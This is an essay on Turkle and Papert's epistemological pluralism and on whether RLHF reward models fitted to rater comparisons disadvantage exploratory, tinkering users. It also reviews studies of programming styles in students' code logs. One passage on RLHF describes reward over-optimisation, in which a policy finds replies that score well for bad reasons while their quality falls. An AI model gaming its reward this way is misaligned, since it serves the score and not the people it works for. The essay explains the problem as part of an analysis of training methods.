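# Epistemological pluralism and the single helpfulness score in AI training

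## The question and the background it needs

Epistemological pluralism is the thesis that more than one way of knowing and thinking is valid, even in formal subjects such as mathematics and programming. In *Epistemological Pluralism and the Revaluation of the Concrete* (1992, first published in 1990), Turkle and Papert argued that people can master computing by different routes and that teaching which accepts only one route drives capable people away. Sherry Turkle is a sociologist of technology, and Seymour Papert was a mathematician who helped create Logo, a programming language for children. Companies now train AI assistants partly on a score for how good each reply is, which they fit to the choices of people who compare replies. The question is whether this training repeats the mistake that Turkle and Papert saw in programming courses, this time with users who work by small, exploratory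 steps.

### One request, two good replies

Suppose a beginner writes to an assistant: "I've just started learning to program. Can you help me make something that draws a row of houses?" This request and the two replies to it are invented.

Reply A is a finished program of about forty lines. Separate functions draw the wall, roof, door and window, another combines them into a house of any size, and a loop at the bottom places five houses side by side. The beginner pastes it in, runs it and sees a street.

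Reply B is six lines long. It draws a square, using a variable called "sides" with the value 4, and it works as it stands. Under the code is one suggestion: change the 4 to a 3, run it again, and see whether the result would do for a roof. (The triangle comes out pointing downwards, so the beginner has something to fix.)

The two replies follow two ways of working that Turkle and Papert contrasted. In the hard approach, taught in the courses they studied, a planner splits a problem into parts and designs a module for each. In the soft approach, a programmer keeps a small program running and changes it one modification at a time, working directly with the code. Here, an "exploratory user" means someone who is using the soft approach at that moment.

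Which reply is more helpful depends on what the user wants. Someone who needs a picture of a street for tomorrow's school project wants Reply A. Someone who wants to find out what a loop does may get more from Reply B, and the same person could be in either position on different days. Knowing that the user likes to tinker doesn't settle the question either. Turkle and Papert observed that exploratory programmers are often happy to learn somebody else's program by playing with it, so such a user might gladly take Reply A and start changing the numbers. The request gives little evidence of what the user wants, since "just started learning" suggests Reply B and "make something" perhaps suggests Reply A.

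### From comparisons to a trained assistant

The method that turns judgments of this kind into training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a language model that developers have already taught to answer requests, usually by having it imitate example answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts, divided what follows into three steps: collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and train the assistant against the reward model. (Other accounts count the preliminary imitation stage as a step and so number the rest differently.)

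To collect comparisons, researchers show a rater a prompt and two replies and ask which is better. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 such choices between summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained InstructGPT, using a method OpenAI later adapted for ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine replies at a time. Ranking nine replies yields 36 comparisons, so this was a quick way to gather data. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the rater was usually not the person who had written the prompt, just as the person who chooses between Reply A and Reply B in the houses example is not the beginner. The contractors had to infer what a customer wanted from the text alone, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they could misread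 the customer's intention.

The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced, so that it puts out one number for a prompt and a reply where it used to put out words. To fit that number to the raters' choices, developers need a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which is much older than language models. Write r(A) for the score of Reply A to a given prompt and r(B) for the score of Reply B. Then

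P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If Reply A scores 1.5 and Reply B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a rater picks Reply A is about 73 per cent. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives about 95 per cent.

Developers fit the reward model by using the formula in reverse. They start with the raters' choices and adjust the model until its scores make those choices as probable as possible. Suppose that 70 per cent of raters prefer Reply A. The best-fitting gap between its score and the other reply's is then the logarithm of the odds, ln(70/30), or about 0.85. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score leaves every prediction unchanged.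 A reward of 1.5 therefore means only that raters would probably choose the reply over one with a lower score, not that the reply is good.

In the last step, the assistant writes replies to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Researchers call the assistant at this stage the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the possible replies to a prompt. Training the policy moves probability from some replies to others.

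Left to itself, this step goes wrong. The reward model is a stand-in for what people want, fitted to a limited set of examples, and a strong optimiser finds replies that score well for bad reasons. Lambert describes the usual course of such a run, in which the score goes on climbing while the quality of the replies levels off and then falls. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the quantity to maximise for a reply y is

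r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where π(y) is the probability that the policy now gives to the reply, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets how much the difference costs. A reply that training has made ten times likelier than before loses 2.3β from its score. Averaged over the policy's replies, the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has drifted from another. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for including it: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of reply, and it keeps the replies similar to those on which they had fitted the reward model. According to Lambert, most RLHF in 2026 still uses a penalty of this sort.

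The size of β matters a good deal for Reply B. If training reaches its ideal optimum, the policy gives each reply its starting probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β). Say the starting model would offer the two replies equally often, and the gap in reward is the 0.85 that a 70–30 split among raters produces. With β at 1, the trained assistant gives Reply A 70 per cent of the time, which happens to match the raters. With β at 0.1, it gives Reply A about 4,800 times for every appearance of Reply B. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of RLHF as a way of combining people's judgments, warn about exactly this: under a weak penalty, a small gap in reward can move a large amount of probability. (They write the penalty with 1/β, so in their formulas a large β means a weak one.)

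A stronger penalty only partly protects the less popular reply, because it preserves the starting model's habits, whatever they were. If that model seldom offered anything like Reply B, a heavily penalised policy will seldom offer it either. The formula also has no term for the person asking.

RLHF is now only one part of the training an assistant gets after its initial pass over large amounts of text. Lambert lists it alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems. Some developers also skip the separate reward model and adjust the assistant directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization, though Lambert describes this as another way to solve the same optimisation problem. So "a single score for helpfulness" is shorthand for the part of training that rests on preferences. That part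 matters a lot in the row-of-houses example. An automatic check could confirm that both programs run, and a check for five houses would favour Reply A, but neither would measure which reply is better for a beginner.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether a single helpfulness score fails some people depends on three separate questions: whether people differ in their approach, whether the score hides the difference, and whether anyone is worse off for it. Evidence that people work in different ways answers only the first.

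The score can reflect some differences between people, because the reward model scores a reply together with its prompt. If a beginner adds "one small step at a time, please" to the prompt, a well-fitted reward model can rank Reply B above Reply A. But the score cannot reflect hidden context, which is researchers' term for anything that influenced a rater's choice but never reaches the reward model, such as who the rater was or how that rater likes to work. A 70–30 split gives the same score gap of 0.85 whether every rater is unsure or two groups each have a firm preference. Halpern and colleagues note that standard methods treat the disagreement as noise around one shared answer.

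The score could also hide a real difference without doing much harm. A beginner who finds Reply A overwhelming can write back "that's too much at once", and the complaint is then part of the next prompt. This remedy depends on users noticing that another kind of help exists and asking for it. Beginners may be the least likely to do so, but finding out requires studying users, because the answer can't be derived from the mathematics of rewards.

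Finally, users could be worse off even if they were all alike. Suppose beginners generally learn less from finished programs than from small working starts. Reply A would then serve nearly all of them badly, and the right fix would be to make the single score favour Reply B. This would be a serious fault in the training, but it would not support pluralism, because a single well-chosen standard would suit everybody. Evidence that assistants harm learning therefore supports Turkle and Papert only if the harm falls unevenly on people who work in different ways.

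### What an analogy can establish

Turkle and Papert wrote about students and programming courses long before anyone trained a language model on ratings, so applying their essay to reward modelling is an argument by analogy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), such an argument starts from two situations that are alike in known respects and infers that a further feature of one plausibly belongs to the other too. Here, both situations apply a single standard of good work to people who might prefer to work otherwise. The further feature is the disadvantage to those people, which Turkle and Papert reported for the courses but which is so far a conjecture for assistants.

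"Plausibly" means that there is reason to take the conjecture seriously and investigate it, but leaves open how likely it is to be true. Counting similarities does not settle how likely it is, because some similarities are irrelevant. The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter condition, that the feature carried over should be causally connected to the resemblance. Her condition is perhaps too strict in general, since it would rule out analogies in mathematics, but it is useful here because it highlights a large difference between the cases. In the courses, teachers applied the standard to the students' own work and told some of them that their way of working was wrong. A reward model scores the assistant's reply, not the beginner's work, so the beginner can ignore Reply A without losing a grade. The cause is therefore missing from the second case if correction by teachers drove students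 away, but it may well be present if students left because they were steadily given only one kind of example and help.

An example from pharmacology, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how a plausible conjecture can be confirmed. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds against muscle spasms when he noticed that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect he had known only from morphine. He conjectured that meperidine might also relieve pain as morphine does, and trials in rats, rabbits, dogs and then people proved him right. The curled tails gave him a good reason to run the trials but did not themselves show that the drug worked. For exploratory users and reward models, the equivalent trial would compare how people with different approaches fare with assistants trained on one score and with assistants trained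 in some other way, and no known study has done this.

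## What Turkle and Papert meant by epistemological pluralism

Turkle and Papert based their case on close studies of children and college students learning to program. They first published it in 1990 in *Signs*, a women's studies journal, and Turkle and Papert's *Epistemological Pluralism* (1992) is a reprint of that version. A revised version appeared in a book in 1991 and in the *Journal of Mathematical Behavior* in 1992. In the original they contrasted "concrete" programmers with "formal" ones, and in the revision they renamed the two approaches "soft" and "hard". They knew that "soft" sounds like a put-down but kept it because avoiding the word would have meant accepting the low opinion that goes with it.

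Philosophers usually use "epistemology" to mean the study of what knowledge is and what makes it valid. Turkle and Papert followed Jean Piaget, the Swiss child psychologist, who set that question aside and compared the kinds of knowing he found at different ages. Their pluralism is therefore about ways of learning a subject and working in it. It doesn't make all answers equally good, since a program that crashes is a failure however its author wrote it.

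### The two approaches

Each approach combines a way of organising work with a way of relating to the material. Planners design modules in advance and act on the program from a distance. Soft programmers work by small changes and feel close to the things on the screen, almost as if they were standing among them.

Turkle and Papert called the soft way of organising work bricolage, a French word for tinkering with whatever is to hand. They took the term from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who had contrasted the analytic method of Western science with a "science of the concrete" in societies he called primitive. Turkle and Papert applied the contrast within one society, since they saw both methods in American classrooms. In their account, a bricoleur has a goal but no full plan, like a cook who goes by taste instead of following a recipe. A bricoleur also expects to make mistakes and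 works by correcting them, whereas a planner treats them as missteps.

Turkle and Papert's account of closeness to the object drew on Evelyn Fox Keller, a historian and philosopher of science who had written a study of the geneticist Barbara McClintock. McClintock worked on the chromosomes of *Neurospora*, a bread mould, which are so small that other researchers had failed to identify them. She said that the chromosomes grew bigger the more she worked with them, until "I wasn't outside, I was down there." Turkle and Papert found a similar closeness in Lorraine, a graduate student in computer science who worked through difficult problems by imagining what the parts of a program felt like from inside. She asked them to keep this anonymous, adding, "I know it sounds stupid."

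Bricolage and closeness usually go together, but a person can have one without the other. Turkle and Papert analysed 70 cases and found that the two dimensions matched in all but nine. The exceptions included planners who had a close relationship with the objects on the screen.

The hard and soft approaches are ideal types, a sociological term for deliberately simplified patterns used for comparison with messier real cases. Turkle and Papert expected few people to fit either type exactly and thought some would be too far from both to classify. They also conjectured that closeness comes first in a child's development and leads to a preference for concrete reasoning, but none of the cases they describe follows a child long enough to test this.

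### Lisa, Robin, Alex and Anne

Lisa, an 18-year-old poet in her first year at Harvard, had long thought she was bad at mathematics. She took an introductory programming course and did well at first. She wanted to write programs as she wrote poems, feeling her way from one element to the next while knowing where all of them were. When she needed a large program, she wrote her own small procedures rather than use ready-made ones from a library.

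Lisa's teachers told her that she was making the work harder than it had to be, and that the right method was to plan and to black-box, which means sealing up a piece of code so that people can use it without seeing how it works. She understood why other people valued this, but she didn't want to start learning that way. Two months into the course she gave in. She called her attempt to become another kind of person with the machine her "not-me strategy", and she began to insist that the computer was "just a tool".

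Robin, a pianist in the same course, learned music by perfecting tiny passages and building up from them, and she wanted to do the same with code. When she told a teaching fellow that she would like to take everything apart, he laughed and said it was a waste of time, and she learned, in her words, to "fake it".

Both women got good grades. Turkle and Papert took this as proof that neither lacked ability, which seems right. But Lisa had switched to her teachers' methods and Robin was at least pretending to use them, so the grades are no evidence that the soft approach would have got either of them through the course.

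The children worked under less pressure. Alex, aged nine, went to the Hennigan Elementary School in Boston, where pupils used computers for at least an hour a day. Most of them made Lego robots move by attaching wheels to a motor. Alex noticed that the motor vibrated, laid the wheels flat to serve as shoes, and let the vibration shuffle the robot along.

He programmed in the same spirit. In Logo, a child steers a "turtle", an icon that draws a line as it moves. The instruction FORWARD 100 RIGHT 90 moves it forward a hundred steps and turns it 90 degrees to the right, so four repetitions draw a square. The child can then name the whole sequence, for example SQUARE, and use that name as a new command. Programmers call a named sequence like this a procedure.

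Alex wanted to draw a skeleton. A hard programmer would write separate procedures for the head, body, arms and legs, or better still a single procedure for any limb, with settings to make it an arm or a leg. Alex considered procedures but chose to put in the bones one by one, repeating instructions wherever he needed them. He thought this was "worth the extra typing" because the repetition gave him a better sense of where he was in the pattern. He also objected that procedures would make him decide early how to divide up the body, when he might later prefer to think about the two hands together instead of each hand with its arm. Professional programmers have the same worry, since a program divided in the wrong places is awkward to change.

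Anne, also nine, liked painting. She made a flock of birds in different colours fly across the sky, disappear, and reappear somewhere else. Each bird was a sprite, a Logo object that keeps moving once a child has given it a speed and a direction. The standard way to make such a bird disappear is to store its colour in a variable, turn the bird invisible, and look up the colour when the bird is due to return. Anne knew this method but preferred to hide the birds as a painter would, by covering them with the colour of the background. She put a second, sky-coloured sprite on top of each bird as a screen. The birds kept their colours, so the program didn't need to store them in variables.

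Anne's classmates and teachers had always placed sprites side by side to make bigger pictures. Anne stacked them to make an object with more complicated behaviour, which Turkle and Papert counted as the invention of a new data structure. Her method works against a plain sky, but a sky-coloured patch would show up in front of a cloud, a problem the standard method doesn't have.

Anne, like Lisa and Robin, wanted her own programs to stay transparent so that she could keep changing them. Planners wanted to finish a piece of code and close it. The preferences were reversed for other people's programs. Soft programmers were happy to learn these by playing with them, but Turkle and Papert observed that planners usually found this intolerable and wanted to understand how a program worked before using it.

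This seems to conflict with Lisa and Robin's dislike of procedures that other people had written, and Turkle and Papert do not remark on the tension. Perhaps Lisa objected because she would have had to build those procedures into her own work, where she wanted to see everything. She might have felt differently about a finished program that she could explore.

### A style or a stage

Piaget also recognised concrete thinking, but he thought children outgrow it. In his theory, they first reason about actual objects and situations, then reach a "formal" stage, where they can reason from abstract propositions. Turkle and Papert replied that formal reasoning is "not a stage, but a style". In their view, a concrete thinker can become increasingly sophisticated without becoming an abstract one.

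Their model for this reply was the work of the psychologist Carol Gilligan. She criticized Lawrence Kohlberg's theory, which arranged moral reasoning in stages that end in universal principles. Gilligan described how two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy, answered a standard problem in which a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug to save a life. Jake called it "sort of like a math problem with humans" and concluded that Heinz should steal the drug, because a life is worth more than money. Amy wouldn't accept the problem as it stood. She thought about the druggist, who probably had a wife of his own, and proposed that Heinz talk things over with him. Kohlberg's scheme puts Amy below Jake. Gilligan argued that Amy was developing along a different path, towards thinking about care and relationships, and that this path deserved equal respect.

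Turkle and Papert borrowed the form of this argument and applied it outside morality. They saw Amy as a bricoleur who stayed in touch with every part of the problem, and Jake as someone who set up the right black box and ran it to get the answer. They criticised Gilligan for later conceding justice to Kohlberg and keeping care for herself, because giving each way of thinking its own subject still leaves abstract thinking ranked above concrete thinking. They knew that critics had attacked her methods, including the way she linked the two voices to gender, but they answered that Amy still illustrates a way of thinking, whether or not girls are more likely to think that way.

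Piaget would have expected a nine-year-old like Anne to think concretely, so evidence that concrete thinking is a style rather than a developmental stage has to come mainly from adults. Turkle and Papert interviewed computer scientists and graduate students and found highly skilled bricoleurs among them, though they don't say how many. They also observed that experienced bricoleurs look like planners when the work is familiar and go back to negotiating when they try something new.

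That pattern counts against the idea that people outgrow bricolage. But it would also appear if nearly everyone planned when they understood the work and tinkered when they didn't. To tell a lasting style from an ordinary response to unfamiliar work, a researcher would have to give the same people familiar and unfamiliar tasks and check whether they still differed from one another.

### The argument

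Turned into premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People who are free to choose go about programming in different ways.
2. The soft way can lead to results as good as those of the hard way.
3. The people who teach programming and set its standards accept only the hard way.
4. Therefore, people will have equal access to computing only if those who teach it accept both.

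Gender does not appear in the argument, although it runs all through the evidence.

### How much people differ

Turkle and Papert reported figures for 40 schoolchildren and 30 college students. They also cited Motherwell's (1988) doctoral dissertation, *Gender and style differences in a logo-based environment*, which studied eight fifth-grade pupils at Alex's school. Motherwell sorted the children into "relational" ones, who treated the computer as much like a person as they could, and "environmental" ones, who treated it as a thing. The last column of the table gives the results of Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, on the published counts.

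| Group and approach | Girls or women | Boys or men | Chance of a gap at least this large if gender made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolchildren, soft | 14 of 20 | 4 of 20 | about 0.4 per cent |
| College students, soft | 9 of 15 | 4 of 15 | about 14 per cent |
| Motherwell's pupils, relational | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | about 49 per cent |

The gap among the schoolchildren is too large to attribute to chance. The gap among the college students could be due to chance, and eight pupils are too few to draw much of a conclusion from. Motherwell was also measuring something narrower than the soft approach, namely whether children spoke to and about the computer as if it were alive.

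The calculation assumes that the researchers picked their cases fairly and labelled them correctly. Turkle and Papert chose the 40 children because they had material on each child's personality and programming. Lisa and Robin came from a larger study of students at Harvard and MIT, but the researchers don't explain how they arrived at 15 women and 15 men. They did disclose that the split between boys and girls was greatest at a wealthy, mostly white private school in the South, so that school may account for much of the overall figure for children.

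Turkle and Papert also did not report any check on the coding, such as having a second person classify the same cases without knowing the first person's answers. They worked from detailed case studies, so whoever assigned the labels almost certainly knew which children were girls and what the theory predicted. Although some people supposedly fit neither type, Turkle and Papert did not say whether the six girls who did not favour the soft approach were all hard programmers.

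The labels are even harder to check because some students were "faking it", using hard methods to please their teachers. Turkle and Papert were interested in what people did spontaneously, so they classed these students as soft. They had never met anyone who felt pressured to give up the hard approach, so they inferred that soft programmers were even more common than in their counts. They thought some frustrated bricoleurs become extremely rigid planners who follow rules without thinking, as children do when they learn to divide fractions by turning the second one upside down.

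All of this is plausible, but it means that a student who plans may be either a planner or a bricoleur posing as one, and Turkle and Papert give no procedure for telling which. Anyone who tries to infer people's preferences from what they do under pressure has the same problem.

### Explaining the gap between boys and girls

In the revised version, Turkle and Papert offered an explanation from object relations theory, a school of psychoanalysis that traces personality to a child's first attachments. According to the theory, an infant is at first closely bonded to its mother. A girl can keep much of that closeness as she grows up because she identifies with her mother. A boy has to separate twice, first from the original bond and then in the Oedipal struggle, the rivalry with his father that Freud described. The theory holds that he is afterwards most comfortable with clear boundaries between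 himself and everything else. This would explain why a boy who overheard a classmate talk about "being a sprite" called it "baby talk" and insisted that he was not in the computer.

In the 1990 version, this theory appears mostly in an endnote. The revision gives it much more room but adds no observations of early childhood to support it. The theory would also have to allow for many exceptions. Across the children and the college students, 12 of the 35 girls and women did not favour the soft approach, and 8 of the 35 boys and men did.

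Turkle and Papert saw no conflict between the psychoanalytic story and a social one, in which adults give boys toy soldiers to command and girls dolls to look after, and praise girls for compromise and boys for decisiveness. The result from the Southern private school seems to favour upbringing, and they themselves attributed it to traditional ideas about how boys and girls should behave. (A defender of the psychoanalytic account could answer that mothers in such families probably did more of the childcare.)

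In *The Technology Question in Feminism*, Faulkner (2001) describes a different approach, in which technology and gender shape each other and neither is fixed. If that is right, the proportion of women who feel at home in programming could change as people revise their ideas of what real programming is.

The argument for pluralism doesn't depend on any of these explanations. If half of men and half of women took the soft approach, a course that accepted only the hard one would still fail half its students.

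### Whether the soft approach works as well

Turkle and Papert supported their second premise with examples of good work by soft programmers, especially Anne, and with one example from outside programming. The motors in the Lego sets turned fast but with little force, so a car stalled on the slightest slope unless the children fitted gears. When a small gear drives a large one, the large one turns more slowly and with more force, and the effect depends on their relative size. Some of the children relied on rules like "large gears are slow and strong", which failed because they take only one gear into account. Others, mostly girls, squirmed and twisted their bodies as they tried to explain what the gears would do, and they got the right answer even though they were less articulate.

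Turkle and Papert acknowledged that reasoning with the body may not be enough for every problem about gears, and said their sample could not show that girls did better overall.

A few good examples are enough to establish the premise, which is only that the soft approach *can* succeed. To find out whether it succeeds as often, researchers would need to collect programs from both kinds of programmer and have judges score them without knowing who wrote which. Turkle and Papert describe no such comparison, and they concede that structured planning makes sense when many people divide the work on a large project. The two approaches could easily work equally well for a nine-year-old's animation but not for an operating system.

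McClintock's career raises a further doubt. According to Turkle and Papert, the scientific establishment recognised her only much later, when other geneticists had reached her conclusions by formal methods. They present this as a story about a soft scientist whom her field was slow to accept. It could also mean that a soft approach is a good way to discover something, but that formal methods are then needed to convince everybody else. This objection is weaker for programming than for genetics, because anyone can run Anne's program and see the birds disappear.

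### Whether computing accepts only one approach

Lisa's and Robin's teachers accepted only one way of working. To show that the two women were not alone, Turkle and Papert cited Turkle's 1987 survey of 37 women in a local computer society. In the original essay, 17 of the women reported *feeling pressure* to change how they worked to be more acceptable, but in the revised version the same 17 had "changed their style to suit the fashion". The original wording is safer, since people can feel pressure and resist it. The survey included no men, so it cannot show that women felt more pressure than men did. The women surveyed also belonged to a computer society, so they had not been driven away from computers.

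The premise is weaker outside the classroom. Turkle and Papert themselves noted that hackers, meaning a culture of virtuoso programmers, would recognise much of bricolage as their own. Goff (1998) took up this point in *Re(2): Human-Computer Interaction*, a message to an academic mailing list. Most early hackers were men, and Goff wondered whether they had gained status by tinkering because it made a man look creative, while it made a woman look "illogical and fuzzy-headed".

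Goff offered no data for this conjecture, but if it was right, Lisa and Robin suffered from prejudice against women rather than against their approach, and teaching that welcomed bricolage might only have raised the standing of the men who practised it. The four college men who favoured the soft approach would have been the obvious people to ask, but Turkle and Papert tell none of their stories.

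### What it would take to accept both

Pluralism in Turkle and Papert's sense requires both a choice of tools and acceptance that a soft programmer's work can be fully grown-up. They welcomed the Macintosh because it let people move icons with a mouse where an IBM computer required typed commands. But its slogan, "the computer for the rest of us", implied that the rest of us need things made simple. Schools likewise let children use Logo in their own way but treated it as a language for those who had not yet reached Piaget's highest stage. In both cases, people could use the soft approach on condition that everyone regarded it as the lesser one.

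Epistemological pluralism is compatible with soft programmers learning to plan. Turkle and Papert described planning as a skill that anyone may learn because a job requires it, and bricoleurs can use procedures too, as long as they don't have to fix all of them in advance. An instructor could therefore agree with much of the essay and still teach black-boxing, provided that students like Lisa could learn it by starting from their own approach.

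The premises lead to unequal access only if students offered a single approach stay away from computing or get less out of it. Turkle and Papert supported this with interviews but no figures. They called Lisa and Robin "computer reticent", meaning that the women could do the work but wanted to keep their distance. They did not count how many such students took a second course, or compare them with students in a course that accepted both approaches.

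Lisa was also reticent because her closeness to the machine frightened her, and a more tolerant instructor could not have removed that fear. She had caught herself looking for feeling in the machine, and said, "It was horrible. I was becoming involved with a thing." Yet she saw nothing odd in her passion for antique pens, and Robin was at ease with her piano. Turkle and Papert thought that musicians benefited from a long tradition of speaking freely about their attachment to an instrument. They hoped that people would come to see the computer the same way, as more like a harpsichord than a hammer.

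## Whether hard and soft styles are stable traits of people

Lisa gave up her way of programming within two months, and Robin learned to hide hers. How deep a programming style goes depends partly on what "style" means. A student who edits her program three lines at a time may do so out of habit. She may also tell an interviewer that she prefers working this way, which is a separate fact because people don't always do what they say they like. Or she may take small steps because she doesn't yet have the skill to write thirty lines that work, in which case the steps will probably get longer as she improves. Or she may have a fixed trait, like left-handedness, that shows up whatever she is learning and that her teachers ought to match.

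Turkle and Papert's argument depends on some people having a habit of working by small rearrangements when left to themselves, for some reason other than not knowing how to plan. The habit also has to last about as long as a course, because a student who tinkered on Monday and was happy to plan on Tuesday would have little reason to object to being made to plan. Preference matters too, since Lisa disliked her teachers' method even though she could use it. But the argument doesn't require a fixed trait. A woman could be a bricoleur with code and a planner in the kitchen, and a course that accepted only planned code might still put her off.

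Turkle and Papert claim more when they explain the two styles than they do in their argument. If closeness to objects begins in infancy, as object relations theory proposes, a person's style should be hard to change and should appear in many parts of life.

### Looking for tinkerers in students' code

Turkle and Papert sorted people by watching and interviewing them. In *Programming Pluralism*, Blikstein, Worsley and colleagues (2014) tried to find the same two approaches in records of students' programming. The software used in an introductory course kept a copy of students' code every time they saved it or compiled it (translated it into a form the computer could run). They give the project's size as about 370 students and 154,000 snapshots, but the snapshots come from 346 students who took the course in two terms of 2012. A separate analysis used 370 students' work on a single assignment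 from 2011.

For the 2012 students, a program compared each snapshot with the one before and counted the lines and characters the student had added, deleted or changed. Blikstein and colleagues took small, frequent edits as signs of tinkering and large, infrequent ones as signs of planning. They expected stronger students to plan more and so write bigger chunks.

They found no such pattern. When they compared each student's average edit size with her exam grade, they got F(1, 279) = 0.005, with a p-value of about .94. The F statistic compares the variation in grades that edit size accounts for with the variation left over, and here edit size accounted for about 0.002 per cent of the total. With 281 students, the data are hard to reconcile with a correlation stronger than about 0.12 in either direction.

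An average can hide a student's shift from large edits to small ones. Blikstein and colleagues therefore divided each assignment into four periods, calculated the share of small, medium and large edits in each, and used a clustering algorithm to group similar students. This produced two clearly different groups, but their final grades differed by only about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.21). The students who made large edits did slightly better. A student picked at random from that group would have a better grade than one picked at random from the other about 56 per cent of the time.

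This null result is more interesting because the assignment instructions repeatedly advised students to plan, and the grading emphasised planning. If planning had helped students to learn, or if graders had merely rewarded the appearance of it, students who made large edits should have done much better than the others. One reading is that students who ignored the advice did nearly as well, which would support Turkle and Papert's premise that the soft approach can work as well as the hard one.

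The other reading is that edit size is a poor measure of planning. A student with a complete plan may still compile every three lines to catch typing mistakes. In *Programming Pathways*, Worsley and Blikstein noticed that some students used their updates to check syntax while others used them to make working code more efficient. Large edits are ambiguous too. In an earlier study of nine students, Blikstein found that novices added code in big batches because they were copying it from sample programs, whereas more experienced students built theirs up gradually. If some large edits come from planning and others from copying, any real connection between planning and grades will look weaker than it is.

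Grades would also not measure the harm that Turkle and Papert described, since Lisa and Robin got good grades and still wanted to keep their distance from computers.

### Changing style during a course

Blikstein and colleagues next tested whether students who changed their way of working did better. They plotted each student's sequence of large and small edits as a curve for each of four assignments, measured how much the later curves differed from the earlier ones, and sorted the class into six groups by amount of change. Groups that changed more tended to rank higher on assignments (p < .08) and, less clearly, on exams (p < .18). These tests had little power because they compared six ranks rather than hundreds of students. One of the groups that changed a good deal came last in both exams. Blikstein and colleagues point out that the fit becomes very strong if they leave out the bottom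 rank as a possible outlier, but this removes the main counterexample.

They describe change as "only weakly predictive" of performance. Stanford's press account made a much stronger claim. Rae-Dupree (2015), in *Stanford study shows success of different programming styles in computer science class*, wrote that students who switched from planner to tinkerer, or the reverse, "were the ones who performed best". The measure can't support this, because it records how much a student's edits changed but not whether she moved from one approach to the other. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether changing style improved students' understanding of the course or better understanding led them to change style.

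The separate analysis of 370 students examined what they wrote as well as how much. The assignment was to program a simulated robot to lay out a checkerboard of markers. Blikstein and colleagues identified 26 typical stages of a program, such as placing a single marker or filling one row correctly, and grouped students by their route through these stages. Some students advanced in small, steady steps. Others got stuck on the same bug for long periods and then jumped from a half-working program to a finished one. The steady group averaged 73.3 per cent on the midterm exam, and the group that got stuck averaged 65.4 per cent (p < .04). In another term the averages were 69.7 and 63.3 per cent, a similar but less certain gap (p < .08).

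Small steps were associated with better results here, in a course that taught planning. But a student who understands loops is less likely to get stuck, so the steady progress may have reflected skill rather than style.

Berland and Martin (2011) more directly support the idea of two good routes. They ran a clustering algorithm on many student logs and found, as Blikstein and colleagues report, that most successful students were either tinkerers or planners. This fits the 1990 thesis well, but it doesn't establish that students who tinkered on one project would tinker on the next.

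### Whether the same people stay in the same group

If hard and soft styles were stable traits, people would stay in roughly the same group over time. Taveter and Lepp (2025), in *Clusters of Solvers' Behavior Patterns Among Beginners and Non-beginners*, checked this in a 16-week Python course at the University of Tartu in Estonia. Using logs from two midterm exams, with samples of 301 and 275 students, they found four types of behaviour, but the types did not persist even within the course. One type ran the program many times and met many errors, another made an unusually large share of syntax errors, a third was balanced on every measure, and the fourth wrote for a long time before running anything.

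That is bad news for anyone who hopes to label students early and rely on the label afterwards. It is less damaging to Turkle and Papert, because two of the four types are largely about making errors, and students who are learning should make fewer. The late starters may look like planners, but a student can put off running her program because she has a plan or because she is afraid of what will happen. (Taveter and Lepp found that one group marked by late running had lower scores, and they recommend teaching students to run their code regularly.)

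Worsley and Blikstein's smaller study offers slight evidence that styles are stable. For each of 74 students, they checked which earlier assignment each later one most resembled in its pattern of edits. For 35 per cent of the students, the third and fourth assignments both most resembled the first, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance. However, this might be because the later assignments called for the same kind of work as the first. To separate the effect of the student from that of the task, one would need to know whether a student's assignments resembled each other more than they resembled her classmates' work on the same assignments. Worsley and Blikstein avoided calling anyone a tinkerer or a planner, and wrote instead about tinkering and planning episodes, which one student can have in a single afternoon.

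Researchers also disagree on whether small steps help. Taveter and Lepp describe work by Bey and Champagnat (2022) in which better students designed the whole solution before submitting it and then fixed the errors, while students who wrote a few lines and started compiling scored lower. This is nearly the opposite of the checkerboard result. Bey and Champagnat also found that weak students changed groups more often, whereas Blikstein and colleagues had loosely tied change to success.

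One difficulty is that a log of edit sizes doesn't show whether a small edit was thoughtful or desperate. An undated research poster, *The role of Tinkering in End-User Programmer Success*, reports that participants who added and deleted code haphazardly had less success than those who tried something out to learn what was possible. As an experiment, a participant called Victoria put the name of a variable into a line that printed a message, and said she wondered what would happen.

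### Two meanings of tinkering

In the 1990 counts, girls took the soft approach far more often than boys. Later studies of how men and women fix bugs in programmable spreadsheets (Beckwith and colleagues, 2006; Burnett and colleagues, 2011) seemed to find the reverse. According to Blikstein and colleagues' summary, women tinkered much less than men and were slower to use features that nobody had explained to them. They also introduced more bugs, because people discovered the helpful features by tinkering.

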